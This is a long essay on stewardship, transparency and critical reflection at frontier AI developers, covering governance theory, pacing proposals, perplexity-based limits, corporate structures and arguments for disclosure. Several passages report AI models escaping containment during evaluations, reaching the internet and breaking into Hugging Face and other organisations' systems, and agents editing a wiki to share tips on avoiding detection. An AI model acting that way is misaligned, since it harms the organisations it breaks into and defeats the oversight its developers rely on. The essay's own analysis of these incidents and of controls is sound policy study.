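# Stewardship, Transparency and Critical Reflection in High-Impact AI Development

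## What stewardship, transparency and critical reflection mean for an AI developer

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Its staff learn before anyone else what a new model can do and where it fails, and the company profits from releasing it. Governments, scholars and the developers themselves have tried to work out what a company in that position owes to everyone else.

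Stewardship means holding and developing a powerful technology on behalf of the other people it affects, and answering to them for how one does it. A transparency obligation is a legal or moral duty to give specified information to the public, a regulator or another party. Critical reflection is an organised practice by which developers look for what is wrong with their own aims, assumptions and plans while they can still change them. It goes beyond testing whether a model meets a standard, because developers also ask whether the standard is the right one and whether the model is worth building.

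Stewardship, transparency and critical reflection depend on one another. Nobody can hold a steward to account without knowing what the steward has done, and a company that never questions its own assumptions has little to disclose beyond test scores.

### Stewards and agents

A steward, in the old sense, ran someone else's estate. Management scholars borrowed the word for a dispute about company executives. Agency theory, long the dominant view in that field, treats a manager as an agent whose interests may diverge from the owners'. It assumes that both sides pursue their own advantage, so the owners need controls to limit the harm from the manager's self-interest. Stewardship theorists assume instead that some managers identify with the aims of the people they serve and don't need these controls.

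The two theories give opposite advice on whether one person should both chair the board and run the company. Agency theorists would separate the jobs so that the board can watch the chief executive, while stewardship theorists would combine them. *Stewardship Theory or Agency Theory* (Donaldson and Davis, 1991) tested the question using shareholder returns and found no support for agency theory and some for stewardship theory. Later work in the same school held that the answer depends on the manager's psychology and the organisation's situation.

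This offers limited reassurance about AI, because Donaldson and Davis looked at returns to shareholders, and both stewardship theory and agency theory concern a manager's loyalty to owners. Most of the people a dangerous model could harm own no shares in the company that built it. If rushing is profitable, an executive could serve the owners faultlessly and still put everyone else at risk. Calling a frontier developer a steward is therefore a stronger claim than the management theorists made, because it implies that the company will act for people who did not appoint it and cannot dismiss it. Agency theorists' suspicion applies more strongly to that claim, since outsiders lack even the controls that shareholders have.

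### How the word entered AI policy

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, brought the term "stewardship" into AI policy. Its ministers adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the first intergovernmental standard on AI, on 22 May 2019 and revised it in 2023 and 2024. The first part is headed "Principles for responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI". The Recommendation defines "AI system", "AI actors" and several other terms but not stewardship, so readers have to infer its meaning from the five principles, which cover well-being, human rights and democratic values, transparency, safety, and accountability. Accountability comes closest to the meaning of stewardship used here. Under that principle, those who build or operate AI should keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable so that they can respond to inquiry, and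 should manage risk in every phase of a system's life.

The OECD addressed these principles to all stakeholders according to their roles. Four years later, at a summit in Britain, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union backed a narrower statement of the duty. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) does not use the word "stewardship", but it states that developers of frontier capabilities have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety. It also encourages openness about plans to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities.

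Neither text is legally binding on companies. The governments behind them named no body to which a developer must answer and set no penalty for falling short, which left the second half of the definition of stewardship, accountability, unresolved.

### What reflection would involve in practice

Science policy research gives a fuller account of careful innovation. In 2013, Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten published a framework for responsible innovation, which they described as collective stewardship of science in the present for the sake of the future. Its four parts are anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. OpenAI's recent record includes an example of each, though some fit better than others.

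Anticipation means thinking systematically about what could happen, including unintended outcomes. In December 2025 OpenAI was working on the assumption that new models could pose a "high" risk, as Coulton reported in *OpenAI* (2025), and was preparing layered safeguards to match. A company that plans this way may take precautions that prove unnecessary.

Reflexivity means that researchers examine their own commitments and assumptions, and accept that other people may reasonably see the problem differently. An accident prompted OpenAI to do some of this. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, its models got around the controls that isolated them and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that the models were running with reduced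 safeguards, to allow full testing, and that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded that isolation alone could not contain a highly capable model, and extended monitoring to almost every use of its frontier models. OpenAI did rethink its methods after the failure, but Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten meant reflexivity to cover purposes as well.

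Inclusion brings in outsiders, above all members of the public, early enough to influence what researchers build. OpenAI's efforts fit this description poorly. The company announced a Frontier Risk Council in the same month as its planning assumption, but Coulton describes it as a group of experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes work by evaluators from four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, who work on site with access to material that the public never sees. These evaluators are also specialists, who can tell a company that a safeguard is weak but have no particular standing to tell it which risks the public is willing to bear.

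Responsiveness is the ability to change course in response to what one has learned. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused internal deployment of a new long-running model after a series of incidents. Its engineers turned the failures they had seen into adversarial tests, and found that improvement on those tests led to safer behaviour once the model was back in use. Such changes cost money, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* put the extra computing during development at 20%.

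### Information about a model, about conduct and about reasons

Calls for transparency often run together several things a company might reveal. The case of Astra, an OpenAI model, helps to pull them apart.

A developer can be open about the model itself, mainly through a system card. The company publishes this document with the model to report its tests, risks and safeguards to users, businesses that build on the model, and researchers. The OECD's transparency principle is largely about this kind of openness. It covers what a system can and cannot do, whether a person is dealing with an AI system, and how someone harmed by its output could challenge the result. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

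Openness about conduct covers how a company's staff use and supervise a model, what has gone wrong, and whether the company has kept its promises. In August 2026 OpenAI revealed that it had paused part of its newest model's training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the new caution to the Hugging Face incident and to early signs of Astra's abilities. Such facts are most useful to regulators, auditors, journalists and rival companies, because they can compare what the company did with what it promised.

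AI developers usually set out their commitments in a safety framework, a published statement of which capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. The company will not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, for cybersecurity. The framework is voluntary, as Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026) points out, although EU law now requires frontier developers to have such a policy. OpenAI publishes the framework partly so that outsiders can see which controls it has promised.

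Transparency also covers the company's reasons for its decisions. Under the Preparedness Framework, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The leadership may accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A statement that Astra is Critical and will have stronger safeguards gives only the outcome of this process. To judge that outcome, readers would also need to know what the advisers recommended, which evidence the leaders found sufficient and how much risk they chose to accept. This information is mainly for those who can overrule or penalise the company, such as a board, a court or a legislature, and for the public on whose behalf a steward claims to act. Developers have begun to set out their reasons in risk reports, which periodically assess the danger from their models, and in safety cases, which are structured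 arguments that an activity is acceptably safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats a full safety case as a goal rather than something the company can already produce.

A developer can do well in one respect and badly in another. For example, it can publish a two-hundred-page system card without disclosing how it uses the model in its own laboratories.

### What outsiders can see, from training to release

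How much outsiders know about a model also depends on the stage it has reached. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides the process into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each new stage. Other companies divide the process differently, but this sequence is a fair guide.

During research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolation. It does not think it can yet rely on the model's good behaviour, so it relies on containment and monitoring. 日本時事新聞 describes three nested barriers: a sandbox that limits the model's permissions, a virtual machine that separates its work from the underlying computers, and a boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Engineers use teams of OpenAI's strongest models to look for holes in these barriers. A central control system can stop a model's output within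 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Outsiders see almost none of this unless the company tells them. On 20 September 2026, an agent working on a training task exploited a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses, and sent a question to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software caught the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began a review three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The public knows these details because OpenAI chose to publish them. The public learned of the July incident more slowly. OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July, but Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the company's corporate restructuring, says the problem began two months earlier, when models in training learned to exploit their training environment.

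Internal deployment begins when employees use the model for real work. At OpenAI, the model can then reach the internet, the staff's Slack messages, the company's source code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI considers this a major change in risk. It first tests the model's alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its developers intend), adds classifiers that block dangerous requests, and monitors everything the model does.

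The gap between what a company knows and what others know matters most during internal deployment. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) focuses on models that perform privileged tasks, such as doing AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models. It includes publicly available models, since these may also do sensitive work inside the company. If such a model were misaligned or compromised, it could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt the training data of its successors. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts internal use with public release, where users notice faults and companies often respond with improvements. Internal use creates no such pressure, and governments generally cannot observe it.

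Charnock and colleagues list what they would have developers report about capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. The list includes how long models work without human steering, what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and whether staff have tried to make a model fool its monitors. The researchers concede that full answers could expose trade secrets or help an attacker, or even a misaligned model, evade the safeguards. They would give the public summaries and pass the sensitive detail to regulators and trusted third parties. That seems sensible, but it leaves the public relying on the judgement of whoever reads the detail.

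Outsiders can learn much more about a model once it is released. OpenAI publishes a system card and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers before release. Millions of users then probe the model in ways no developer would think of. The company continues to look for misuse across accounts. Its policy is to investigate failed safeguards even when no harm resulted, and to disclose them where possible and appropriate. Any employee may propose publishing an incident. If colleagues disagree, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision on what to disclose.

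Before all of these stages, a company decides whether to train a given model at all. It does so during planning and design, the first stage in the OECD's version of the lifecycle. Critical reflection can have the most influence at this stage, which is also the one outsiders have the least information about.

### Three positions and the facts that divide them

People who accept most of the above still disagree about what should follow. Some would trust frontier developers to govern themselves carefully. They argue that the companies have the knowledge, and that a scrupulous developer that withdrew would leave the field to others. Their case depends on whether executives keep acting as stewards when it becomes expensive, and on whether internal reviews and reflection change a company's decisions.

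Others would leave the decisions with the companies but add enforceable duties to disclose. They care whether publication changes what companies do and whether outsiders can check what is published. OpenAI has moved some way towards this view. In October 2026 it called for harmonised rules on the transparency and accountability of AI laboratories, and for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release. It also wants governments to intervene to help pace frontier AI development, which goes beyond disclosure.

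The third position is that no private company should hold this kind of discretion. Some supporters want binding public control, while others think conscientious people should refuse to build such systems. Both groups need to show that self-government and disclosure fall short in practice. Those who favor public control must also show that public authorities would do better, and those who favor refusal must show that it would reduce the danger instead of shifting it to less careful developers. A question for all three camps is whether developers' employees, who can see what outsiders cannot, can object and whether anyone with authority listens to them.

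## The case for careful stewardship by the companies that build

The fullest arguments for careful self-government come from people who run the companies in question. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes the most complete case in two essays, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). His central claim is that a company can serve the public by building dangerous systems itself, provided it builds them carefully. He does not ask governments to leave the companies alone, and the later essay proposes legislation.

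### Amodei's premises

The argument starts from the claim that others will build powerful AI whatever any one company does. Amodei considers a halt infeasible, and also undesirable because of what AI could do for medicine and poverty and because authoritarian states might build it first. A cautious company that stayed out would therefore give up its influence and prevent nothing. This is persuasive for a single company deciding whether to withdraw, but much less so for all of them together, since only a handful of firms work at the frontier and each can cite the others as its reason for continuing. Amodei seems to recognise this, as two of the three steps in his plan concern coordination.

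He then argues that developers' choices affect how large the danger is. Whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer installed and how the developer tested them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the company trained it, how well researchers can look inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei thinks developers can make the risks "very small" if they make the right choices.

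Few people would dispute that choices matter, but it is harder to show that developers know, or soon will know, which choices make the risk very small. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. His figure covers careless developers as well as careful ones, so it does not contradict Amodei, but it suggests that one of Amodei's senior researchers has limited confidence that developers will make the right choices in time.

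Amodei then describes how one careful company can influence the rest of the industry, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them. Good practices also attract talented people, and rivals copy the practices to compete for those people. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, and that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He admits that the leading company has the most power to improve other companies' practices but also speeds up the field by being ahead.

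This claim depends on a comparison with a world without Anthropic, which nobody can observe. It holds only if higher standards across the industry reduce the danger by more than an extra strong competitor increases it. Amodei says that the company's record validates the strategy, and that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead. The story about recruits makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show how large the effect is.

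The last premise, that developers must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, is new for Amodei, and the September essay gives two reasons for it. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since roughly the summer of 2026 because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second is the Hugging Face incident. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In 2023 he thought a slowdown made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He believes researchers can learn this from today's models, and that one or two extra years of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

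This premise is somewhat awkward, because the acceleration and the incidents, some of them at Anthropic, came after the company had spent six years trying to raise everyone's standards. Amodei could answer that things would otherwise be worse, and he may be right. But the race to the top has not been enough by itself, and he now also appeals for coordinated slowing.

### What the pacing plan commits Anthropic to

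The September plan has three steps. The first, "embedded evaluators", would require every frontier developer to give a team of outsiders ongoing access similar to that of its employees. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both training processes and finished models. Amodei compares this to banking supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The second, "democratic coordination", means that companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. The third, "global coordination", would extend the effort to authoritarian governments. Nolan reports that it would begin with agreements in everyone's interest, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

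The promise of embedded evaluators is the only one of the three steps that binds Anthropic alone. The company promised to give these evaluators the same access as its own risk-assessment teams and to let them publish without its editorial control, and it has since begun working with such evaluators. This is a substantial concession for a private company, but it commits Anthropic only to being watched, and the company could honour it completely without slowing down. Slowing down depends on the other two steps, and Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce.

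By November Amodei was asking for legislation built on five principles. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, have them tested and audited, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep recursive self-improvement from becoming complete, and would pace the advance of frontier AI more generally. Such a law would make September's voluntary promise a legal requirement for every frontier developer. Amodei adds that Anthropic has taken first steps towards following the framework voluntarily and hopes to formalise them over time, though the company can withdraw them until it does.

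### OpenAI's thresholds

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI made its own proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by its chief executive, Sam Altman, its president, Greg Brockman, and the company. They call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and they also propose two principles, which Downes (2026) quotes in a commentary. The first would set "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and the second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold.

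According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of the proposal, OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. If several companies followed the same rules, each would know what the others had to do before building more capable AI. OpenAI wants the first check to test how well people can monitor a model, but it has not said where the first threshold lies or what evidence a company would need to pass.

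Downes calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because making progress conditional on safeguards is different from having no rule. Still, no company could break the rule yet, because it specifies neither a number nor who judges compliance.

OpenAI has at least offered something to measure. A week earlier, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of perplexity over time in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability p to the word or word fragment that comes next. The log-perplexity, also called the loss, is the average of −log p over the text, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally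 likely options. Pachocki argues that progress in prediction tracks progress in general because most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the log-perplexity of 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, some seven times faster. gw (2026), a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, attributes the acceleration to a backlog of ordinary research that paid off all at once, after OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. If so, the acceleration is weaker support for Amodei's fear of runaway progress than it looks.

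A more serious problem with capping perplexity to slow development is that it measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach the model to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A cap would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period, which came from later training and from models that reason before they answer.

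Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much future progress such a cap would miss. He modelled the scores of 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, as a function of perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (range 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. He also mentions that developers could cheat, since a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity however capable it was.

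Anthropic answered on 4 December, when Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but says it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which a complete pacing regime would have to mitigate. As Kaplan describes the OpenAI idea, companies could individually commit not to cross a common limit until each one's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Perplexity could be one of several alarms in such a scheme, but based on Ivanov's numbers it could not be the only one.

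### The White House Accord

In a comment that Don't Worry About the Vase reproduces, Altman said that companies had agreed under the "White House Accords" to establish safety standards, and that discussing perplexity could further that goal.

The document he meant is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI). Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. First, a company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack other systems. Second, an internal team should check that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. Third, an independent outside auditor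 or evaluator should check the controls again. Fourth, an independent board committee should receive reports from everyone involved.

Amodei credits the Accord with advocating steps similar to his embedded evaluators, but an external audit is a looser requirement than a permanent team with the access of employees. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, and Basu (2026) summarized the terms similarly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The signatories accepted that writing the measures into law may eventually make sense. For now, the highest authority in the scheme is a committee of the company's own board, so the scheme depends heavily on who chooses the board and whose interests the directors have to consider.

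### Whom the board serves

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware public benefit corporations. In an ordinary corporation, directors owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit named in the company's charter and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. This protects directors who give up profit for safety, but it does much less to make them do so. Under the statute, the people affected cannot sue directors for failing to balance these interests. Only shareholders can, and they must generally hold at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if the company is listed. The company must report on its public benefit every two years, but only to its shareholders.

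Anthropic added another body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the company described it in 2023, the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of the directors at first and, in stages, a majority. This gives them real power, since a board can replace a chief executive, but they exercise it mainly through the directors they choose, not by voting on whether to train or release a model. The trustees choose their own successors. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

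OpenAI began as a nonprofit. *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research, safety research, and safety collaborations* records that OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which on paper has power over the company. It appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its safety and security committee can require safeguards or halt a release, and on safety questions the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. OpenAI accepted these terms in negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities, so some public officials have a continuing interest in whether it keeps them. The weakness was that almost all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure took effect, so they were overseeing a company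 they helped direct.

These arrangements partly address the concern that agency theorists would have about a steward nobody can dismiss, because trustees or a foundation can dismiss the directors. But the public has no say in choosing the trustees or the foundation's board, and the power to halt a release is most useful when the people who hold it are willing to use it against colleagues.

### The duties of a steward

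The reasons Amodei and OpenAI give for building AI at all imply five duties, though neither lists them. A steward must know, contain and disclose the risks, stop when warranted, and answer for the result.

If the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, developers must learn enough to choose well. They must do this during training and internal deployment as well as before release, because a model can help build its successor or break into another company's systems before any customer has used it. Under OpenAI's proposed check on monitoring, a company that could not tell what its model was doing would have to wait until it could.

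The claim that a careful company is better than a careless one means little if the careful company fails to contain its models, so companies that make this claim have a duty to contain them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both had failures. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation.

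A careful steward should disclose both the practices it wants other companies to adopt and its own failures. A race to the top requires companies to publish their good practices so that rivals can copy them. They also need to publish their failures to be accountable, but they have less reason to do so. Nolan reports that OpenAI kept quiet about an episode in which its agents took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it to share tips on avoiding detection. Outside researchers revealed it.

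The position is vaguest about the duty to stop. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. OpenAI has temporarily paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. But neither company specifies what evidence would oblige it to stop for longer. For the promise to constrain a company, the company would have to name that evidence in advance, while it still had little to lose by doing so, and let someone else judge whether the evidence had appeared.

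Answering for the result means explaining decisions to people who can impose consequences. Trustees, a foundation and a board committee can impose them from within the company. Amodei's proposed legislation would add outside authorities. Without them, the company would answer mostly to people it or its allies selected.

### Conflict of interest and competition

A critic can accept all five duties and still doubt that these companies will fulfil them. Each company judges when its own product is safe enough to develop further, and profits from deciding that it is. Jacob Coxon, who spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, saying that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan adds that some former Anthropic employees say competition from OpenAI has strained the company's founding commitment to put safety before speed.

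Amodei's reply is partly that Anthropic has given up revenue for its principles. That is better evidence of good faith than a statement of values would be, but the company could afford those losses, so it does not show what Anthropic would do if caution threatened its survival. The embedded evaluators are a better reply, because they do not depend on the public trusting the company's motives. They can report a bad decision but have no power to reverse it.

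The two companies give different answers on competition. Amodei holds that market forces can reward safety, and recent events give him modest support. OpenAI had outside evaluators working on site within about two months of Anthropic's promise to admit them, although the Accord and public alarm over the summer's incidents may have mattered as much. The influence also seems to run both ways. After OpenAI released its perplexity data, Don't Worry About the Vase called on Anthropic to do the same, and Kaplan did so within two weeks of OpenAI's release. Pachocki acknowledged that publication gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, so it involved some sacrifice. But sharing a curve is a far smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, and neither example shows one company slowing down because another did.

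OpenAI's leaders put more weight on commercial pressure. In July, Altman proposed a global body that could "guard against the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). His models included aviation safety rules and the International Atomic Energy Agency. In September, he told Fortune that companies needed to put egos and competition aside (Oreskovic, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, 2026). That same month, Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national safety rules based on capability in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting across borders.

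These replies are sensible, but they concede a good deal. If a company cannot safely hold back unless its rivals do too, its executives' good intentions are not a sufficient safeguard. The best case for stewardship is therefore that companies should build carefully until binding rules arrive, and it weakens the longer those rules take or the more the companies shape them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own safety standards body, to open by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, it would operate without government oversight.

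## Why developers may owe the public information

Most of the disclosure that Amodei and OpenAI describe is still voluntary. Supporters of a transparency obligation think outsiders have a claim to some of this information whether or not the company wants to share it. They give several reasons, some of which may justify disclosure to a regulator but not to the public.

### People at risk and people in charge

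The simplest reason is that people are entitled to know about a danger someone else creates for them. Surgeons explain the risks of an operation before the patient agrees to it, and drug makers print warnings on the packet, so that the person who would suffer the harm can refuse.

Frontier AI doesn't fit this pattern well. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) contrasts it with seat belts and tobacco, where individuals can do much to reduce their own risk. Once AI systems are widely used, nobody can meaningfully opt out of their effects on society. Someone who has never used a chatbot could still die in an epidemic that a chatbot helped to start. Disclosure can help that person take precautions, complain, sue or vote, though it can't give them the choice a patient has. If a hospital learns early enough that a new model can find unknown security flaws,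 it can repair its systems before the model is released. People in this position need an early, clear statement of what could go wrong and have little use for the technical details.

An entitlement to know about a risk makes sense only if the possible harm is grave and the person creating it knows something that the people exposed don't. Almost everything people do puts strangers at some small risk, and nobody expects drivers to notify the pedestrians along their route. Frontier developers meet both conditions by their own account, as OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra and Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction illustrate.

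Developers may also owe the public information because of the power they hold, even if their models are perfectly safe. They decide what their models will refuse to do, who gets access to them and how much risk is acceptable. People who hold that kind of power over others normally have to explain how they use it. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want outsiders to see why a company made a decision, what evidence it had, and what the benefits and drawbacks were. In a court brief summarised in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, argues that large technology companies control access to information about their own systems. It wants people to have this information as citizens as well as consumers.

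Many powerful private companies keep secrets, and most people accept this because customers can leave and the law sets limits. The argument from power is therefore only as strong as the discretion that markets and laws leave a company. Frontier developers have a lot of discretion, since their own boards are the highest authority over many of their safety decisions.

The argument also needs somebody who can act on the information, such as a court. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain that American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, even if a whole industry does less. Their example is a 1932 case in which a court found that a tugboat owner had breached the duty of care by not equipping the tug with a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost without it. Someone harmed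 by an AI model could make the same kind of argument, but would have to find out which precautions the developer took and which it considered and rejected. Kierans and colleagues note that the opacity of AI companies makes this hard.

Litigation can force such facts into the open, but usually late. Evidence that smoking causes lung cancer was strong in the 1950s, but the four largest American tobacco companies didn't settle with 52 states and territories until 1998, after lawsuits had exposed what the companies knew. They agreed to payments that Bommasani and colleagues put at $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. After an AI catastrophe, there might be nobody able to pay that much. Nuclear operators have the same problem, and US law caps their liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry, even though an accident could do more damage than that. If compensation might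 be impossible, people have a stronger claim to the information before an accident.

### What lawmakers can't find out for themselves

In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have regulated the safety of large AI models, and asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to help the state find an effective approach. The group's final report, published in June 2025, recommended a policy of "trust but verify", in which lawmakers draw on developers' expertise and have independent people check what developers tell them. It did not endorse any particular law.

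The reasoning starts from what the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI calls an evidence dilemma. Lawmakers who act early may impose measures that turn out to be useless, but if they wait for proof, it may be too late to do anything. Bommasani and colleagues suggest softening the dilemma by starting with rules that produce evidence. Lawmakers who require developers to publish their safety practices, protect whistleblowers and collect reports of accidents will know more when they decide whether to go further. This makes disclosure attractive to people who disagree about how dangerous AI is, because each side expects the evidence to support its view.

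Much of the argument that developers may owe the public information rests on the histories of the tobacco and oil industries. In 1954 tobacco manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty about smoking, while privately funding research that confirmed the danger. When the first American warning label arrived in 1966, the companies successfully lobbied to keep it to a single line. The oil industry behaved similarly. ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, but the company told the public that such projections were speculative. In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute published a booklet that played down the risks of burning more fossil fuel, six months after an engineer told its own task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

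Bommasani and colleagues say that AI companies need not share these motives. The comparison is also flawed because independent scientists had published the link between smoking and cancer well before the first warning label, and academic projections of warming agreed with the oil companies' own. Lawmakers lacked the will to act at least as much as they lacked the facts, and the companies exploited that by spreading doubt. Disclosure alone would not have solved this, which is one reason the California group insists on verification.

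In another respect, the case for disclosure is stronger for AI than for tobacco. Epidemiologists could show that smoking kills by comparing the death rates of smokers and non-smokers, without help from tobacco companies. Outsiders cannot run a comparable study on a model that exists only inside a laboratory, and if its developer says nothing, lawmakers may not know there is anything to study.

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) say governments would need developers to report their current and upcoming training runs, expected uses, safety test results, and incidents, including near misses (failures that could have caused serious harm but did not). When they wrote, a database of more than 2,000 AI incidents already existed, but it covered only harm that deployed systems had done. They also mention that early drafts of the EU's AI Act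 did not address foundation models, the general-purpose models on which most modern AI products depend. Regulators would have been very unlikely to overlook these models if they had known what developers were working on.

The weak point is governments' ability to use the reports they receive. An agency gains little from a safety evaluation it can't understand, and Kolt and colleagues concede that governments would need significant time and talent to build the ability to understand this material, protect it from theft and respond to it.

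### Why the market won't bring everything out

An economist might reply that no duty to disclose is needed, because companies with good news will publish it and customers will assume that companies that stay silent have bad news. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made versions of this argument in separate 1981 papers.

Suppose the quality of companies' products is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its own quality and can prove it for free. Customers pay what they think a product is worth, and value every silent company at the average quality of the silent ones. If all companies stayed silent, customers would value each of them at 50. Every company above 50 would then do better by disclosing. Once those companies have disclosed, the average among the silent falls to 25, so every company above 25 has a reason to disclose, and the average falls to 12.5. This continues until all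 but the very worst have disclosed.

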